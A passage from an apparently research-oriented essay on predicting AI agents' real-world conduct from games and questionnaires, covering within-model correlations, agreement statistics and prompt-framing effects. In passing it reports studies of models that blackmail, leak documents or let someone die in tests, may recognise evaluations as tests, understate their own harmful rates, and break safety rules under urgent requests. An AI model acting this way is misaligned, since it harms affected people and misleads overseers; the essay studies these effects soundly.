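The loading is how strongly the answer to a statement depends on the trait. Psychologists estimate baselines and loadings from a sample of people, and may compare scores between two groups only if the test has measurement invariance. This means that individuals with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can't assume this when they compare people with language models. A model that picked the same option every time would get average scores near the middle of the scale, because many questionnaires include some statements worded in the opposite direction. Human averages are also near the middle, so the model could appear to have a normal human personality.

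This is a good argument against reading a model's score as a measure of a human trait, or assuming that a test which predicts people's behaviour will predict a model's. It is weaker against calculating a new correlation on the model itself. If a game predicted when a model keeps its agreements, the company could use it without knowing whether the game measures anything like human cooperativeness. Sühr and colleagues also ask whether a model should count as an individual, a population or something else, and want researchers to justify their answer instead of choosing whatever is convenient.

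### Contexts

A set of personas usually represents a population of people, whereas a set of contexts represents the circumstances a model will encounter. The two can overlap. If a company gives its AI purchasing agent a persona, that persona is part of the agent's context.

Using contexts in place of people suits a company that has already chosen its model and has to decide how to use it. If the model defects more often in the game when the other player is a competitor, and also breaks more agreements with competitors, the company could have an employee approve deals with competitors and leave the rest to the model.

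To find this out, a researcher needs a test score and an outcome from every context. In the earlier example, the model cooperated in 70 of 100 games and kept 55 of 100 agreements. No correlation could be calculated from that single score and outcome. Suppose the researcher had divided the same games and agreements among five contexts, with 20 of each per context. The figures are again invented.

| Added to the model's instructions | Cooperative moves in the game | Agreements kept at work |
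|---|---|---|
| You have dealt with the other side for years | 95% | 75% |
| A manager will review your decisions | 85% | 60% |
| (nothing) | 70% | 65% |
| Your department must cut its costs | 55% | 30% |
| The other side is a competitor | 45% | 45% |

The averages are still 70 and 55 percent, but the deviations from them are no longer zero. The products of the paired deviations add up to 1,200, and the squared deviations add up to 1,700 for the game and 1,250 for the work. So r = 1,200/√(1,700 × 1,250), or about .82. This is a within-model correlation, calculated across contexts for one model.

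Suppose instead that the researcher used the five additions only in the game and observed the model's work in five unrelated jobs, such as ordering paper or booking a courier. Even if the ten percentages were the same, the researcher would have no correlation to report, because nothing would connect the 95 percent in one game to any particular job. There are 120 ways to match five scores with five outcomes. Depending on the match, the correlation could be anywhere from −.98 to .98, and the average over all 120 is exactly zero.

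A researcher can create the pairs by putting the same framing in the test and the work task, as in the table. The researcher writes a sentence that makes sense in both, adds it to both sets of instructions and leaves everything else unchanged. Kocielnik and colleagues similarly paired questionnaires with behavioural tasks by matching the system prompt, the sampling temperature and the random seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers used to pick words. Of these, the seed connects the two tasks most weakly, because the same random numbers lead to different words after different text.

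With this method the researcher controls what varies, and can choose features likely to recur in many settings, as Mischel and Shoda did with teasing. But a framing can mean different things in the two tasks. Years of dealings with a supplier are a good reason to keep an agreement, but they make little sense in a game played only once. A framing can also amount to an order. If both sets of instructions told the model to honour every commitment, the correlation would have the same weakness as the correlation between questionnaires and posts in Serapio-García and colleagues' study.

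The other way is to reuse the opening of a real conversation. A researcher could make two copies of the first ten messages of a recorded exchange between a purchasing agent and its employer. In one copy, the next message asks the model to play the game. In the other, the work continues until the model has to keep or break an agreement. Each opening then supplies one test score and one outcome. Developers already do something like what happens in the second copy when they run deployment simulations, in which a new model continues recorded conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave.

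Openings from real conversations include details that a researcher would not think to invent, and a random sample of them reflects how people actually use the model. But two real openings differ in many ways at once, so it is harder to tell which feature made the model less cooperative. Many conversations also have to be left out because they never reach an agreement that the model could break. Finally, a prisoner's dilemma is so out of place in an ordinary conversation, such as an order for office chairs, that the model may recognise it as a test.

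With either method, the game and the work need separate sessions, because in a shared session the model might keep an agreement only to be consistent with its moves in the game.

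## What does a correlation across contexts tell us, and what does it leave out?

A researcher who tests several models in the same contexts can calculate more than one correlation from the results, and the correlations can have opposite signs, as they did for the typists. Suppose three models play the game and do the purchasing work under four framings, which describe the other side as a rival, a stranger, a friend or an old partner. The figures, which are invented, give the percentage of cooperative moves in the game and the percentage of agreements kept in the purchasing work.

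| | Rival | Stranger | Friend | Old partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, game | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 40 |
| Model A, work | 46 | 42 | 38 | 34 | 40 |
| Model B, game | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 55 |
| Model B, work | 61 | 57 | 53 | 49 | 55 |
| Model C, game | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 70 |
| Model C, work | 76 | 72 | 68 | 64 | 70 |

In the game, all three models cooperate more with friends than with rivals. At work, they keep fewer of their agreements with friends, perhaps because a friend is more likely to forgive a late delivery. The correlation between cooperating in the game and keeping agreements at work is +1 across the three models' averages, but −1 across contexts for every model. Pooling all twelve pairs of scores gives +.46.

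### Splitting the covariance

The pooled figure is a mixture of the other two. To see how, write x for a game score, x̄ₘ for the average game score of the model that produced it, and x̄ for the average of all twelve game scores. Each score's deviation from the overall average then has two parts:

x − x̄ = (x̄ₘ − x̄) + (x − x̄ₘ)

A score's difference from the overall average is the sum of two parts. The first is how far the model's average is from the overall average, and the second is how far the score is from the model's average. For Model A with a rival, this gives −30 = −15 − 15. For its work score, it gives −9 = −15 + 6.

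Covariance is the average product of the two measures' deviations. Multiplying the two split deviations gives four products. Two of them combine a between-model part with a within-model part, such as −15 × 6. These cancel when we add up a model's four contexts, because the deviations from a model's own average always sum to zero. What remains is:

pooled covariance = between-model covariance + within-model covariance

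Variance is the covariance of a measure with itself, so it splits in the same way.

| | Between models | Within models | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 150 | −50 | 100 |
| Variance of game scores | 150 | 125 | 275 |
| Variance of work scores | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Correlation | +1 | −1 | +.46 |

Each correlation is the covariance in its column divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. For the pooled data, that is 100/√(275 × 170).

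The pooled correlation depends on how far apart the models' averages are. If they were 5 points apart instead of 15, the between-model covariance would shrink from 150 to about 17, while the within-model covariance would stay at −50. The pooled correlation would be −.46, even though the between-model correlation would still be +1 and the within-model correlations −1.

Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, published an equation of this kind for correlations in 1950. Rearranged, and with models in place of Robinson's geographic regions, it is:

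r(pooled) = r(between) × √(Bx × By) + r(within) × √[(1 − Bx) × (1 − By)]

Bx is the share of the variance in game scores that lies between models, and By is the same share for work scores. In the example, Bx is .55 and By is .88, so the equation gives .69 − .23 = .46.

Robinson used data from the 1930 United States census. Among individuals, being born abroad correlated with being illiterate at .118. Across nine regions of the country, the correlation between the percentage of immigrants and the percentage of illiterate people was −.619, because immigrants tended to live in regions where more people could read. Sociologists had often used regional correlations, which Robinson called "ecological correlations", as substitutes for individual ones. The ecological fallacy gets its name from that term.

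The correlation was also stronger when people were combined into larger groups. Between being black and being illiterate, it was .203 among individuals, .773 across 48 states and .946 across the nine regions. The correlation between two tests could rise in a similar way if a researcher first averaged the scores of each developer's models.

A pooled correlation of zero may result from two real relationships with opposite signs. In *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020) describe typists whose speed and accuracy correlate at .50 across people and −.50 within each person. If all the variances are equal, these cancel and the pooled correlation is zero.

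A researcher can remove the differences between models by subtracting each model's own averages from its scores before correlating them. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) explains how to do this in studies of people by fitting parallel lines, one for each person. In the paper's invented data on ten people with five observations each, the repeated measures correlation is .96, while the correlation across the ten people's averages is .13. The method gives a single figure for everyone, which falls towards zero if the relationship varies widely from person to person. A company that has already chosen its model should therefore look at that model's own correlation.

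### A model that always cooperates

Models A and C both have a within-model correlation of −1, although A keeps 40 percent of its agreements and C keeps 70. Subtracting a model's average removes its level, so a within-model correlation reflects only its pattern across contexts. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores likewise leaves Bakdash and Marusich's coefficient unchanged.

The coefficient is undefined for a model that behaves the same way in every context. If a fourth model cooperated in every game and kept every agreement, the formula would again give zero divided by zero, even though this model would be the easiest of the four to predict.

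A correlation can't be computed when the measured rate is the same in every condition. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately, to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. They then correlated each model's predicted and measured rates across conditions. They had to leave out nine of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because the measured rate was zero in every condition. One evaluation puts a model in situations where it could resort to blackmail, leak documents or let someone die. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano did none of these things in any of the 24 conditions of 20 runs each.

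An average correlation from such a study therefore describes only the models that misbehave in some conditions. Blandfort and Pawar also give a score of zero to any prediction that is the same for all conditions, since it does not rank them. A model that correctly predicted it would never misbehave would therefore not have raised the average. They warn, however, that the best-behaved models may have recognised the evaluations as tests. If so, a record of no misbehaviour would be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

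Educational researchers have argued about a similar problem. Most standardised tests compared pupils with one another, whereas a criterion-referenced test compares each pupil with a fixed standard, such as adding nine out of ten pairs of fractions correctly. ("Criterion" here means the standard, not an outcome the test is meant to predict.) James Popham and T. R. Husek argued in 1969 that variability between people is irrelevant to such a test. If the teaching is good and the whole class gets full marks, the scores have no variance and cannot correlate with anything, but the teacher has still learned that the pupils can add fractions. Dziuban and Vickery (1973) report in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* that Popham and Husek therefore expected teachers to have difficulty interpreting the usual reliability and validity coefficients.

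Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, objected that this confuses a sample with a population. A test may show no variance in one class, but it must show some in the whole population it was designed for. Most of Popham and Husek's point still holds, but the objection seems right, because full marks are evidence of learning only if pupils who had not learned the material would have scored lower.

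Dziuban and Vickery describe one way to check this. In a 1970 dissertation, Stephen Ivens wrote six questions for each of ten objectives in a statistics course, gave them to students before and after the course, and ranked the questions by how much the results improved. A researcher could similarly check a cooperation game by running it on a model trained or instructed to defect. If that model also cooperated every time, perfect scores from other models would mean very little.

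Even a sound test against a fixed standard may not answer the company's question. In *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures* (1980), Linn argued that many uses of these tests contain hidden predictions. If a pupil answers 75 percent of a random sample of questions correctly, we can estimate how the pupil would do on the remaining questions under identical conditions. A school that uses the score to decide who needs extra lessons is also predicting later performance, which requires separate evidence. Similarly, a model that cooperates in every sampled game would probably cooperate in other games from the same set, but the company needs evidence from work to know whether the model also keeps agreements with suppliers.

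### A test that reads 30 points too high

Suppose a model keeps 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent of its agreements in five contexts, and scores 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on the game in those same contexts. The correlation is 1 because the points lie on a rising straight line. But if the company used the game score as its forecast, it would overestimate the share of agreements kept by 30 percentage points in every context.

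Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, warned doctors about this mistake. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one. The readings correlated at .94, and the two meters' averages differed by only about 2 litres a minute. But for an individual, the small meter could be expected to read anywhere from 80 litres a minute below the large one to 76 above it, a range too wide for clinical use.

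Bland and Altman recommend reporting the average difference between two measures together with "limits of agreement", which lie two standard deviations of the differences above and below that average. In the game example, the average difference is 30 points and both limits are also 30, because the error never varies. A company that knew this could subtract 30.

Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact questions from each evaluation and asked each model to forecast how often it, or capable AI agents in general, would behave in a certain way. The two kinds of forecast had similar average correlations with the models' actual behaviour, .24 and .28. But in the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the forecasts were 9 percentage points lower when models were asked about themselves. The correlations alone would not have revealed this bias.

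Agreement matters most when two instruments are supposed to measure the same quantity. A game and a purchasing job do not have to give the same percentage, as long as the company can convert one into the other. The usual conversion is a regression line:

expected outcome = intercept + slope × test score

For the test whose scores are 30 points too high, the intercept is −30 and the slope is 1. A slope of .5 would mean that the share of agreements the model keeps rises by 5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in its game score.

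Estimating the line requires observing the model at work in at least some contexts, and a line from one model may be badly wrong for another. In the three-model example, all the lines have a slope of −.4, but the intercepts are 56 for A, 77 for B and 98 for C. From C's average game score of 70, A's line predicts that C will keep 28 percent of its agreements, but C actually keeps 70 percent.

The statistician Lawrence Lin proposed a single figure for agreement in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). It measures how close the points are to the line on which both measures are equal. VSNi, which makes the statistics program Genstat, gives it as the ordinary correlation multiplied by a correction factor:

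concordance = r × 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

Here v is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and u is the difference between the two averages divided by the square root of the product of the standard deviations. If the two averages match and the two standard deviations match, the factor is 1 and the coefficient equals r. For the test whose scores are 30 points too high, r and v are both 1 and u² is 4.5, so concordance is only .31.

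The five-context example from the previous section, in which one model's game and work scores correlated at .82, shows how these measures complement each other.

| Measure | What it describes | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How closely the points follow any straight line | .82 |
| Average error | How far the game score is above or below the work score | 15 points too high |
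| Intercept and slope | How to convert a game score into a forecast | 5.6 + .71 × game score |
| Average miss after conversion | How wrong the converted forecasts are, ignoring direction | 8 points |
| Lin's concordance coefficient | How closely the two scores agree without conversion | .59 |

The conversion roughly halves the typical error, from 15 points to 8. The error would probably be larger than 8 points in new contexts, because the line was fitted to these five.

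### How the range of contexts changes the correlation

Restriction of range affects correlations across contexts as well as across people. Suppose work scores follow a straight line with slope b, and that individual contexts depart from this line with a standard deviation of e. If the game scores have a standard deviation of s across contexts, then:

r = b × s / √(b² × s² + e²)

The table uses a slope of 1 and an error of 10 points.

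| Standard deviation of game scores across contexts | Typical error of a forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 points | .45 |
| 10 points | 10 points | .71 |
| 20 points | 10 points | .89 |

In all three rows, the company's forecast for any particular deal is equally accurate. Only the variety of contexts differs.

With people, the range of scores depends on who applies and whom the employer hires. The researcher testing an AI model often writes the contexts and so sets the range, perhaps without meaning to. Adding one framing that orders the model to honour every commitment and another that orders it to cheat would probably widen the range of both sets of scores and raise the correlation, without making the game any more useful to the company.

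A narrow range of data can also make a correlation misleading. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 diabetic patients whose waist measurement and body mass index correlated at .85. The researchers divided the patients by body mass index, found a weak or absent correlation in the middle groups, and concluded that measuring waists was especially important for those patients. Bland and Altman similarly divided a different sample, which had an overall correlation of .82. Every group had a lower correlation than the whole sample, as they expected, but the regression line in each group would be the same apart from chance.

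A company that deals only with friendly suppliers might likewise find a low correlation between the game and the work, even if the line predicted as accurately for its contexts as for any others. Researchers who report a within-model correlation should therefore also report how widely the scores varied and which contexts produced them.

Lin's coefficient has the same weakness. If the contexts in the 30-point example were half as spread out, with 30 to 50 percent of agreements kept and game scores of 60 to 80, the coefficient would fall from .31 to .10, even though the error would still be exactly 30 points in every context. The slope, the intercept and the size of a typical error depend less on the range, provided that one straight line fits all the contexts. With percentages, the relationship has to flatten near the top, because a model that already keeps 98 percent of its agreements has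 almost no room to improve.

### Choosing, approving and restricting a model

The decision a company has to make determines which of these measures it needs. The last column of the table refers to the three models at the start of this section.

| Decision | Measure needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which model to use | Between-model correlation | The game correctly ranks C first |
| Whether to approve one model | The model's level at work | C keeps 70 percent of its agreements |
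| Where to restrict the model | The model's pattern at work, and how well the test tracks it | C's lowest game score is with rivals, but it breaks most agreements with old partners |

To choose a model, the company should use a correlation computed from models like those on its shortlist. In *BenchScope* (2026), the rank correlation between two benchmarks, MATH (mathematics problems) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories), was −.64 in a selected group of 188 models but positive on the full leaderboard. The sign differed largely because the two groups contained different mixes of model sizes. The full-leaderboard correlation would have misled someone choosing among the 188 models.

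An overall ranking may also be a poor guide to a particular use. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) compares ten models on many benchmarks of how AI affects people. GLM-5.2 ranked ninth for beneficial effects overall but first on a benchmark of support for creativity, where it passed 87 of 96 tests. A company that wanted a model for creative work would do better to use the creativity ranking.

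Approval requires a standard as well as a ranking. *Setting Standards* makes this point about certifying people. If an examiner passes a fixed number of candidates, the most able will pass, but none is guaranteed to be skilled. Suppose the company needs a model that keeps at least 80 percent of its agreements. The game ranks A, B and C perfectly, but the company should reject all three because none meets that standard.

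A within-model correlation doesn't show the model's average level, because the calculation subtracts it. To estimate that level at work, the company can observe the model there in a sample of contexts or forecast it from other models. In the example, each of the three models has the same average score in the game and at work, so the company might expect a new model that averaged 60 in the game to keep about 60 percent of its agreements. This forecast would be weak because it is based on only three models.

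The level also depends on how common each context is. C's 70 percent applies if the company deals equally often with rivals, strangers, friends and old partners. If 70 percent of its deals were with old partners and 10 percent with each of the other three groups, C would keep about 66 percent.

To decide where to restrict a model, the company needs to know where the model is least reliable. C keeps 76 percent of its agreements with rivals and 64 percent with old partners, but in the game it cooperated least with rivals. If the company relied on the game scores, it would have an employee approve deals with rivals and let C deal alone with old partners, where it is less reliable. If the company knew that the within-model correlation was −1, it could reverse this rule and use the game to find the riskier contexts. If the correlation were close to zero, the game would not help with this decision,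 however well it ranked the models.

Even an accurate pattern may not justify a restriction. C's results at work vary by only 12 points. A company that needed only 60 percent of agreements to be kept would have no reason to restrict C in any of the four contexts, and one that needed 80 percent would have to restrict it in all of them.

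## How much does a model's behaviour vary with prompt and context?

A within-model correlation exists only if the model behaves differently in different contexts. Some of those differences come from paraphrases, which change a prompt's wording or format but not its meaning, for example by labelling the two moves in the prisoner's dilemma "1" and "2" instead of "A" and "B". Others come from framings, which present the situation differently, for example by calling the game a business deal.

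Most researchers treat paraphrase effects as measurement error. If a model cooperates in 80 percent of games with one set of labels and 60 percent with the other, the labels give no reason for the difference, so the researcher averages over them. Framing effects are harder to dismiss because people sensibly treat a competitor differently from a friend, and a model's response to that difference may be part of the disposition the researcher wants to measure. Averaging over framings would also erase any if-then signature of the kind Mischel and Shoda found in children.

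Whether variation counts as error depends on what the researcher wants to predict. If a company's staff write their instructions in many styles, the model's behaviour under each style affects the company, so even variation caused by a meaningless difference in style is real behaviour. Conversely, a researcher who wants to know how cooperative a model is in general may see its reaction to the word "competitor" as a distortion.

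### Paraphrases and the scoring of answers

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured how much paraphrases matter compared with a change that ought to matter. They gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models, which anyone can download and which have between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. One was the Big Five Inventory. The other was the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Each prompt had five parts, and each part came in five versions:

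- the persona
- the wording of the persona's description
- the task instruction
- the wording of the questionnaire statement, such as "Is talkative" or "Is often chatting"
- the symbols for the answer options, such as 1 to 5 or A to E

Each statement has 3,125 prompts, and only the choice of persona should affect the answer. Schwager and colleagues define a prompt artefact as a shift in the distribution of answers between prompts that mean the same thing.

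For every prompt, they recorded the probability the model gave each of the five answer options. They compared two prompts by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. If one prompt puts all the probability on "agree" and another all on "neutral", the distance is 1. On the Big Five Inventory, the average distance between two prompts for the same persona and statement ranged from .50 to 1.05, depending on the model. So changes that should have made no difference typically moved the answer by half a step to a full step on a five-point scale.

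The main result is a ratio:

artefact share = A / (A + P)

Here P is the share of variation that the choice of persona explains, and A is the sum of the shares for the other four parts. For most models and most statements, the artefact share was above 50 percent. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artefact share was between 80 and 100 percent for most models. Changing the task instructions or option symbols affected the answers more than rewording the persona or the statement did. Personas mattered more in larger models, but even at 14 billion weights the artefact share exceeded 50 percent for some statements.

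Crossing the 50 percent threshold is less serious than it sounds, because the artefact share counts four of the prompt's five parts and would be 80 percent if all five mattered equally. The personas also gave the models little information about the traits being measured. One describes a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography and yoga, which is almost no help in judging whether she is manipulative. Personas with explicit trait levels, like those of Serapio-García and colleagues, would probably have explained more of the variation.

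Some of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six question-answering benchmarks, with 12 versions of the prompt for each. They compared two scoring methods. The first, which is common for multiple-choice questions, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, without reading what it would have written. The second uses another model to judge whether the written answer is correct.

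On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across prompts under the first method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The judge also made the ranking of models more consistent. For four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from .30 to .92. On mathematics problems, however, automatic scoring by a program that recognised equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judge's.

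Human annotators then checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. For 73 percent of the questions, the answer was right under every prompt or wrong under every prompt. For the other 27 percent, and for 48 percent of graduate-level science questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. The models always produced the most likely next word, so apart from occasional mistakes by annotators, these changes came from the wording. Hua and colleagues present the 73 percent as evidence of robustness, which it is for average accuracy, but a model's average can stay stable across paraphrases while the questions it gets right change. Factual questions also have a correct answer that a capable model should reach from any wording, whereas there is no such answer to whether to cooperate in a game.

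Schwager and colleagues also read option probabilities, so the same objection applies to their results. They reply that two of their models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, put about 98 percent or more of their probability on valid answers, and that paraphrases still moved those answers by about .6 of a step. This rules out badly formatted answers as the main cause, at least for those two models. Schwager and colleagues leave open whether written answers would have been steadier, and they draw no conclusion about large proprietary models. They switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models they tested.

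### The same payoffs with a different story

Games allow a cleaner test of framing because a researcher can change the story without changing the payoffs. Lorè and Heydari did this in *Strategic behavior of large language models* (2023), testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. A survey by Teo (2026), *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, lists all three models, which are now several generations old, as sensitive to framing.

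*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results for five newer models (Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5). Six copies of a model play a game in which each starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, or 20 per player if split equally, the players keep what they have left. If it does not, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a probability that the players know in advance. When that probability is zero, contributing is a waste.

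In the original prompt, the pool is a "climate account", the loss is a "disaster", and the group "must" reach the target. Two other versions paraphrase this prompt. A neutral version replaces the loaded terms with plain ones, such as "a shared account". A final version keeps the neutral story and adds that only the player's own cash payoff matters. The table gives the average contribution per player. The first five rows combine games with a 10 percent and a 90 percent risk of catastrophe.

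| Prompt | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Qwen | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 18.4 | 35.1 |
| First paraphrase | 21.3 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 31.8 |
| Second paraphrase | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Neutral story | 21.0 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 | 39.7 |
| Neutral story, selfish goal | 20.0 | 20.1 | 13.9 | 8.2 | 37.7 |
| Original, no risk | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
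| Neutral story, no risk | 18.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 39.8 |
| Neutral story, selfish goal, no risk | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |

For every model except Grok, the paraphrases changed the average by no more than one unit. This is some evidence that larger models do not share the instability of small ones, although two paraphrases and 20 games per cell cover very little of what users might write. The neutral story made almost as little difference. Four of the five models still contributed when there was no risk, even with the moral language removed.

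The selfish goal had a much larger effect. With no risk, it cut Claude's contribution from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. But telling a player what to care about is closer to giving an order than to telling a story, so this result mostly shows that the models follow instructions. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal and did not test a goal of helping the group.

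Outcomes can also vary when a model's average behaviour is steady. Qwen3-235B contributed 18.4 units on average, close to an equal split, but its groups reached the target in only 2 percent of games across all levels of risk. They fell short because almost every copy contributed nothing in the last round. How often copies contributed nothing in that round varied widely from prompt to prompt.

The models did respond to how other players behaved. In another part of the experiment, each model played with five scripted partners who always contributed 0, 2 or 4 units per round, at five levels of risk. For all the models except Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, while risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 percent. For a player who always made the most profitable choice, risk would have explained half of the variation.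 How much these models seem to react to context therefore depends on whether a researcher varies the risk or the partners.

Communication can have an even larger effect with the payoffs unchanged. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) used a four-player stag hunt, in which players choose between a small, safe reward and a larger one that depends on the others' cooperation. In groups of four different models, the cooperation rate was 0 percent without communication and 96.7 percent when each player could first send a single word. In groups of two pairs of related models, the rate rose from 52.2 to 100 percent. In another game, where players contributed to a common fund and could punish one another, messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 percent.

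These are among the largest context effects on cooperation in models, but they shouldn't count as error, because a promise from another player is evidence about what that player will do, and a sensible agent takes it into account. A cooperation score from games without messages would poorly predict the behaviour of a purchasing agent that exchanges emails with suppliers before every deal.

### Urgent requests and unhappy events

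Experiments with tools come closer to a purchasing agent's work. Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, wrote 52 harmful requests in Korean, such as secretly sending someone's private files to an outsider, and paired each with a harmless request on a related subject. Every request came in six forms, the bare request and five that added an opening. One opening was polite, one was indirect, one cited a superior's orders, one claimed urgency, and one offered to take responsibility for any trouble. Three Qwen3 models handled each request three times, with simulated tools such as file access and public posting.

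When the models had no tools, Kim's scoring program found no unsafe replies to any form. With tools, the models sometimes broke a safety rule, and the table gives the percentage of the 156 attempts at harmful requests in which they did.

| Form of request | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Polite | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Indirect | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
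| Superior's orders | 1.9 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Urgent | 5.8 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| User takes responsibility | 0.6 | 4.5 | 6.4 |

Urgency had the highest rate in all three models. However, the urgent opening also told the agent to leave procedural checks until later, so a model that skipped a check was partly doing what the user asked. The agent also received a label naming the form of the request, so the main experiment cannot separate the label's effect from the wording's.

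Kim therefore ran a second experiment comparing an urgent opening that included an instruction to follow procedure with a calm opening of similar length. Violations were still more common with the urgent opening, at 7.7 versus 2.6 percent for the smallest model, 5.1 versus 1.9 percent for the middle one and 8.3 versus 6.4 percent for the largest, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The calm opening was not quite neutral, because it included an instruction to review the request calmly, which may have made violations rarer.

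The form of a request also affected which harmful tasks led to a violation. In the second experiment, Qwen3-32B committed violations in 12 of the 52 tasks when the request opened by citing a manager. The three other openings led to violations in nine more tasks. Some of those nine might also have led to violations with the manager opening if Kim had repeated it more often.

Differences on the harmless requests were far larger. Qwen3-8B completed 11.5 percent of them in the neutral form and 94.2 percent when the user offered to take responsibility. Qwen3-32B was the best of the three models on neutral requests, but Qwen3-8B was the best on average over all six forms. Scoring may again partly explain the differences. Kim counted a task as complete if the agent made the right tool calls or produced the right changes in the simulated system, but one harmless request was for a written security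 checklist, which a model could write well in its reply without using a tool.

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested more dramatic changes of situation, using prompts that placed a model in one of six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, or in one of six life events, such as marriage or unemployment. The model then answered a Big Five questionnaire that scores each trait out of 60. When the prompt described a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism rose by 11.6 points, while its extraversion fell by 10.3 and its agreeableness by 5.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion rose by up to 9.3 points when the prompt described a marriage or a new relationship.

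Yu and colleagues conclude that models overreact to life events compared with people. For divorce, the average size of the change across the five traits was .05 standard deviations for people, about 1.5 for GPT-4o-mini and more than 6 for Gemini. But the standard deviation for people reflects differences between individuals, whereas for a single model it presumably reflects differences between repeated answers, which are very small. Much of Gemini's apparent overreaction may therefore come from how little its answers vary.

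The prompts also told the model to immerse itself fully in the situation and warned that the place and the event might influence its reactions. A model that reported the same mood after an imaginary divorce would arguably have failed the task. The experiment is informative about how much personality scores depend on the prompt, but it gives little evidence of how the same model would treat a supplier.

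Some of the published figures are also suspect. The effects of life events on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b equal the human effects multiplied by one constant per trait. In Claude, for example, the effect on openness is 1.3 times the human effect for all six events. Separate measurements of a model would not produce such a match, so only the results for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini are usable here.

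### Where a paraphrase ends

Several of these experiments contain changes that could count as either a paraphrase or a framing. In Schwager and colleagues' study, the 28-year-old persona sometimes puts off reviewing her finances. In one rewording that they treat as equivalent, she has "financial struggles" and feels economic pressure. Portraying her as more anxious in the second version would be a correct reading of the prompt. Schwager and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify that two prompts mean the same thing, and they point out that rewording the persona was among the changes that affected answers least.

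Kim asked three native speakers to judge the requests. On a five-point scale, they rated every form at least 4.9 for preserving the original intent. They rated the superior's orders 4.1 and the urgent form 4.6 for suggesting that the agent could skip checks. So requests with the same goal can still imply different ways of reaching it.

Even when an edit only deletes words, it can be hard to say whether the prompt's meaning has changed. Huynh and colleagues removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split and left the rules unchanged. Qwen3-235B's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. A player could still have worked out the equal split from the rules, but the prompt no longer suggested what players normally do.

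Translating a prompt can also change a model's behaviour. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players contribute to a common fund, in both English and Vietnamese. They found that the language sometimes affected behaviour as much as the choice of model did. A good translation keeps the meaning, but the language of a prompt is also a clue to who the other players are and what customs they follow.

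One workable rule is to ask whether a change to the prompt or context gives a sensible agent a reason to act differently. Naming the other side as a competitor does, unlike swapping "A" for "1". Reasons vary in strength, so the rule will not settle every case. It works best when researchers apply it before they see the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to call every unwelcome difference an artefact.

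A researcher can also write several paraphrases of each framing and compare the variation between paraphrases with the variation between framings. Otherwise, an effect of wording can be mistaken for an effect of framing. Grok's contributions rose from 35.1 to 39.7 units when the neutral story replaced the original one. If Huynh and colleagues had used only the second paraphrase of the original story, they would have found a rise from 20.6 to 39.7, and might have concluded that a neutral story nearly doubles Grok's cooperation.

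### How much of the pattern belongs to one model?

Contexts may affect all models in much the same way, or each model in its own way. If all models break more agreements under the same conditions, a company that wants to know where its purchasing agent is unreliable could find most of the risky contexts from tests of other models. Otherwise, it has to test the model it uses.

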